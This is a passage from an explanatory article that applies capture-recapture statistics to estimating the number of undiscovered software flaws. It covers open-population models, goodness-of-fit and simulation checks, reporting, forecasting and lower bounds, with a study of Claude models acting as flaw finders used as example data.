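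The stock estimate can still be right because it uses how many known flaws remain, which retests show to be 200, and not how many unknown ones survive. If searchers find half of the flaws in version 2, they find 410, including 100 known ones, and the estimate is 200 × 410 / 100 = 820.

Without retests, the stock estimate also requires recently found flaws to last as long as those found earlier. In the four-release example, suppose developers silently fix half of the 500 flaws found in round 2. Searchers later find 140 of the 500 again instead of 280, and the estimated stock rises from 1,000 to 1,500. McDonald, Amstrup and Manly (2003), in *Tag loss can bias Jolly-Seber capture-recapture estimates*, also found overestimates when tagging killed animals or when tags fell off. A lost tag corresponds to a missed match between bug reports.

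Pollock thought that differences in survival would matter little if they were unrelated to differences in capture probability. The two may be unrelated for animals released alive, but patching links them, because developers fix the flaws that people find.

The team can check for false births by running each newly found flaw's test on the previous version, as with the robust design. Of the tests for the 310 flaws newly found in version 2, about 285 would also fail on version 1 and 25 would not. Since searchers found half of the flaws present, those 25 represent about 50 births, which can replace the faulty estimate.

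### Checking the fit

A goodness-of-fit test compares the recorded counts with the fitted model's predictions. Montana State University's *Testing GOF & Estimating Overdispersion* does this with a table showing when trappers next caught the animals released on each occasion. In one row, they caught 45 animals on the first occasion after release, 1 on the second and 2 on the third. The model predicted 45.1, 2.8 and 0.1. The third count is well above its prediction, but two animals are too few to prove much.

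The mismatch is larger in Tal and colleagues' results. Besides matching the scanner's findings, the Claude models reported 161 other potential issues. If every issue had the same chance of appearing in each run, that chance would have to be about 0.41 to produce the total number of reports.

| Runs that reported the issue | Expected with equal chances | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 43 | 80 |
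| 2 of 5 | 60 | 24 |
| 3 of 5 | 42 | 23 |
| 4 of 5 | 14 | 12 |
| 5 of 5 | 2 | 22 |

Far too many issues appeared only once or every time for all issues to have had an equal chance of being found. Some of this excess comes from pooling five configurations, and some of the issues that appeared once were probably false positives. Both are good reasons not to apply a simple formula to these counts.

Two comparisons are particularly useful for an open population. Among the flaws found in a round, those found for the first time should turn up in later rounds as often as those found before. If they turn up less often, that suggests false findings or unrecorded patches. Known flaws that searchers missed in a round should turn up in the next round as often as known flaws they found. If the missed flaws turn up less often, that suggests they are harder to find.

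These comparisons have little power when data are sparse. In the program with 100 easy and 900 hard flaws, searchers in round 3 would find about 49% of the flaws found in both earlier rounds and 30% of those first found in round 2. With only 68 flaws in the comparison, chance would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. The gap in the second comparison would be smaller, 37% against 30%. An estimate of 160 could therefore easily pass both tests even though the program has 1,000 flaws.

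#### Simulating from the fitted model

When counts are too small for standard tests, investigators can check the model by simulation. They use the estimated stock, survival, births and capture probabilities to generate perhaps 1,000 artificial records, then analyse each one in the same way as the real record. If the real record fits worse than nearly all the artificial ones, something is wrong with the model.

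Simulation can also prevent false alarms. Montana State University describes a data set on swifts with a deviance of 7.7 per degree of freedom. Deviance measures how far a model is from fitting perfectly, and in large samples the ratio should be near 1. A ratio of 7.7 would normally suggest a poor fit, but data simulated with almost no extra variation gave a higher ratio about half the time. The actual variation was only about 1.05 times what the model allows.

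Program MARK's *Median chat* explains this procedure, which looks for the amount of extra variation at which half of the simulated ratios exceed the real one. The procedure replaced a simpler simulation test that was biased for Cormack–Jolly–Seber data. It can also overstate the variation, by as much as 15% in one test, but its typical error was smaller than that of an older alternative.

Extra variation often arises because searchers find flaws in clusters, for instance when one spots a mistake and then checks for it everywhere. This does not necessarily bias the estimate, but it makes the interval too narrow. If the variance is twice what the model allows, the standard error of 37 in the first Lincoln–Petersen example becomes about 53.

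According to Program MARK, any lack of fit in a Jolly–Seber model can only come from the recaptures, so a good fit can't show that unknown flaws are as easy to find as known ones. Theodoro recommends reviewing how the data arise instead of relying on the estimate to detect problems with it.

A team can at least simulate the assumption failures it considers likely. The Lincoln–Petersen example estimated a total of 200 flaws, 60 known and 140 unknown. If searchers were 25% more likely to find a known flaw than an unknown one, there would be 140 × 1.25 = 175 unknown flaws and 235 in total. If they were 20% less likely, the total would be 172.

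### What to report

An estimate means little without the version it describes and the way people searched. A report on that example might contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Version and date | Version 4.2, frozen on 2 November 2026 |
| Searchers | Two teams of human testers, 100 hours each, neither seeing the other's finds |
| Identity rule | Two finds are the same flaw if they have the same root cause |
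| Counts | 60 and 50 finds, 15 of them shared |
| Estimated stock | 200, with a 95% interval of 139 to 288 |
| Not yet found | 105, with an interval of 44 to 193 |
| If known flaws are 20% harder or 25% easier to find | 172 or 235 |
| Most likely error | Too low, because some flaws are much harder to find |

The estimate covers only flaws that the kind of searcher used can find. In Tal and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort found 48% of the missing resource limits, six times the share that Opus 4.6 found. Estimates from repeated runs of each model would therefore cover different sets of flaws.

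The raw counts let readers recalculate the estimate and judge its precision. Pollock warns that when an estimate is too low, it tends to look more precise than it is. With 18 shared finds instead of 15, the team would report 167 flaws with a standard error of 26. With 12, it would report 250 with a standard error of 56. If the true number is 200, both estimates are wrong, but the low one looks about twice as precise.

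For a release decision, the team can also state the share of one-off reports, which Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas propose as a bound on the chance that a user meets an unreported flaw. The team should calculate this share from user reports on the same version, with the allowance described earlier for recently fixed bugs.

### Forecasting the next version

The stock in the next version is whatever survives plus whatever developers add:

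N(t+1) = φ · N(t) + B

Suppose the current version has an estimated 820 flaws, 90% of flaws survive each release and developers introduce 60 new ones. The forecast for the next release is 0.9 × 820 + 60 = 798. If the standard errors are 70 for the current total, 0.02 for the survival rate and 25 for the number of new flaws, and the errors are independent, the 95% interval is about 661 to 935. The errors will usually be related, because the team calculates the number of new flaws from its estimates of the total, so it is safer to draw all three values together from the fitted model and repeat the forecast for each draw.

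If survival and births stayed constant, the stock would eventually settle at B/(1 − φ), which is 600 here. But neither is likely to stay constant for long. If the next release contains twice as much new code, births might double to 120, and the forecast would be 858.

False births also distort forecasts. In the earlier example with 820 flaws in version 2, the method would use a survival rate of 0.5 and 320 births to forecast 730 flaws in version 3. After the search of version 2, developers know about 510 flaws and 310 remain unknown. If survival rates and births stay the same, version 3 will have 600 flaws, made up of 255 surviving known flaws, 295 surviving unknown flaws and 50 new ones. The team should forecast known and unknown flaws separately when it intends to patch what it has found.

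### When no flaw turns up twice

Suppose two searches of a frozen version each find 30 flaws, with none in common. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate is then infinite. Chapman's correction gives 31 × 31 − 1 = 960, but with no rediscoveries, this figure depends entirely on the correction.

The data do support a lower bound. If the version has N flaws, the searches should share 30 × 30 / N on average. When the average is 3, there is only about a 5% chance of sharing none, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. An average of 3 corresponds to

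N = 900 / 3 = 300

So the team can say with roughly 95% confidence that there are at least 300 flaws. An exact calculation raises the bound to about 330.

If two searches find no flaws in common, their results set no upper limit on the number of flaws. With 10,000 flaws, the searches would share none about 91% of the time, and with a million they would almost certainly share none. Theodoro's estimator also returns no upper limit when the lists it compares have nothing in common.

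The bound of 300 assumes that the searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. If both searches tend to find the same easy flaws, the bound still holds, because they would then be even less likely to share none. The bound fails if the searches specialise in different flaws, as two teams with different tools might. For example, if one team found all 30 flaws in the login code and the other found all 30 in the image loader, the version could contain only those 60.
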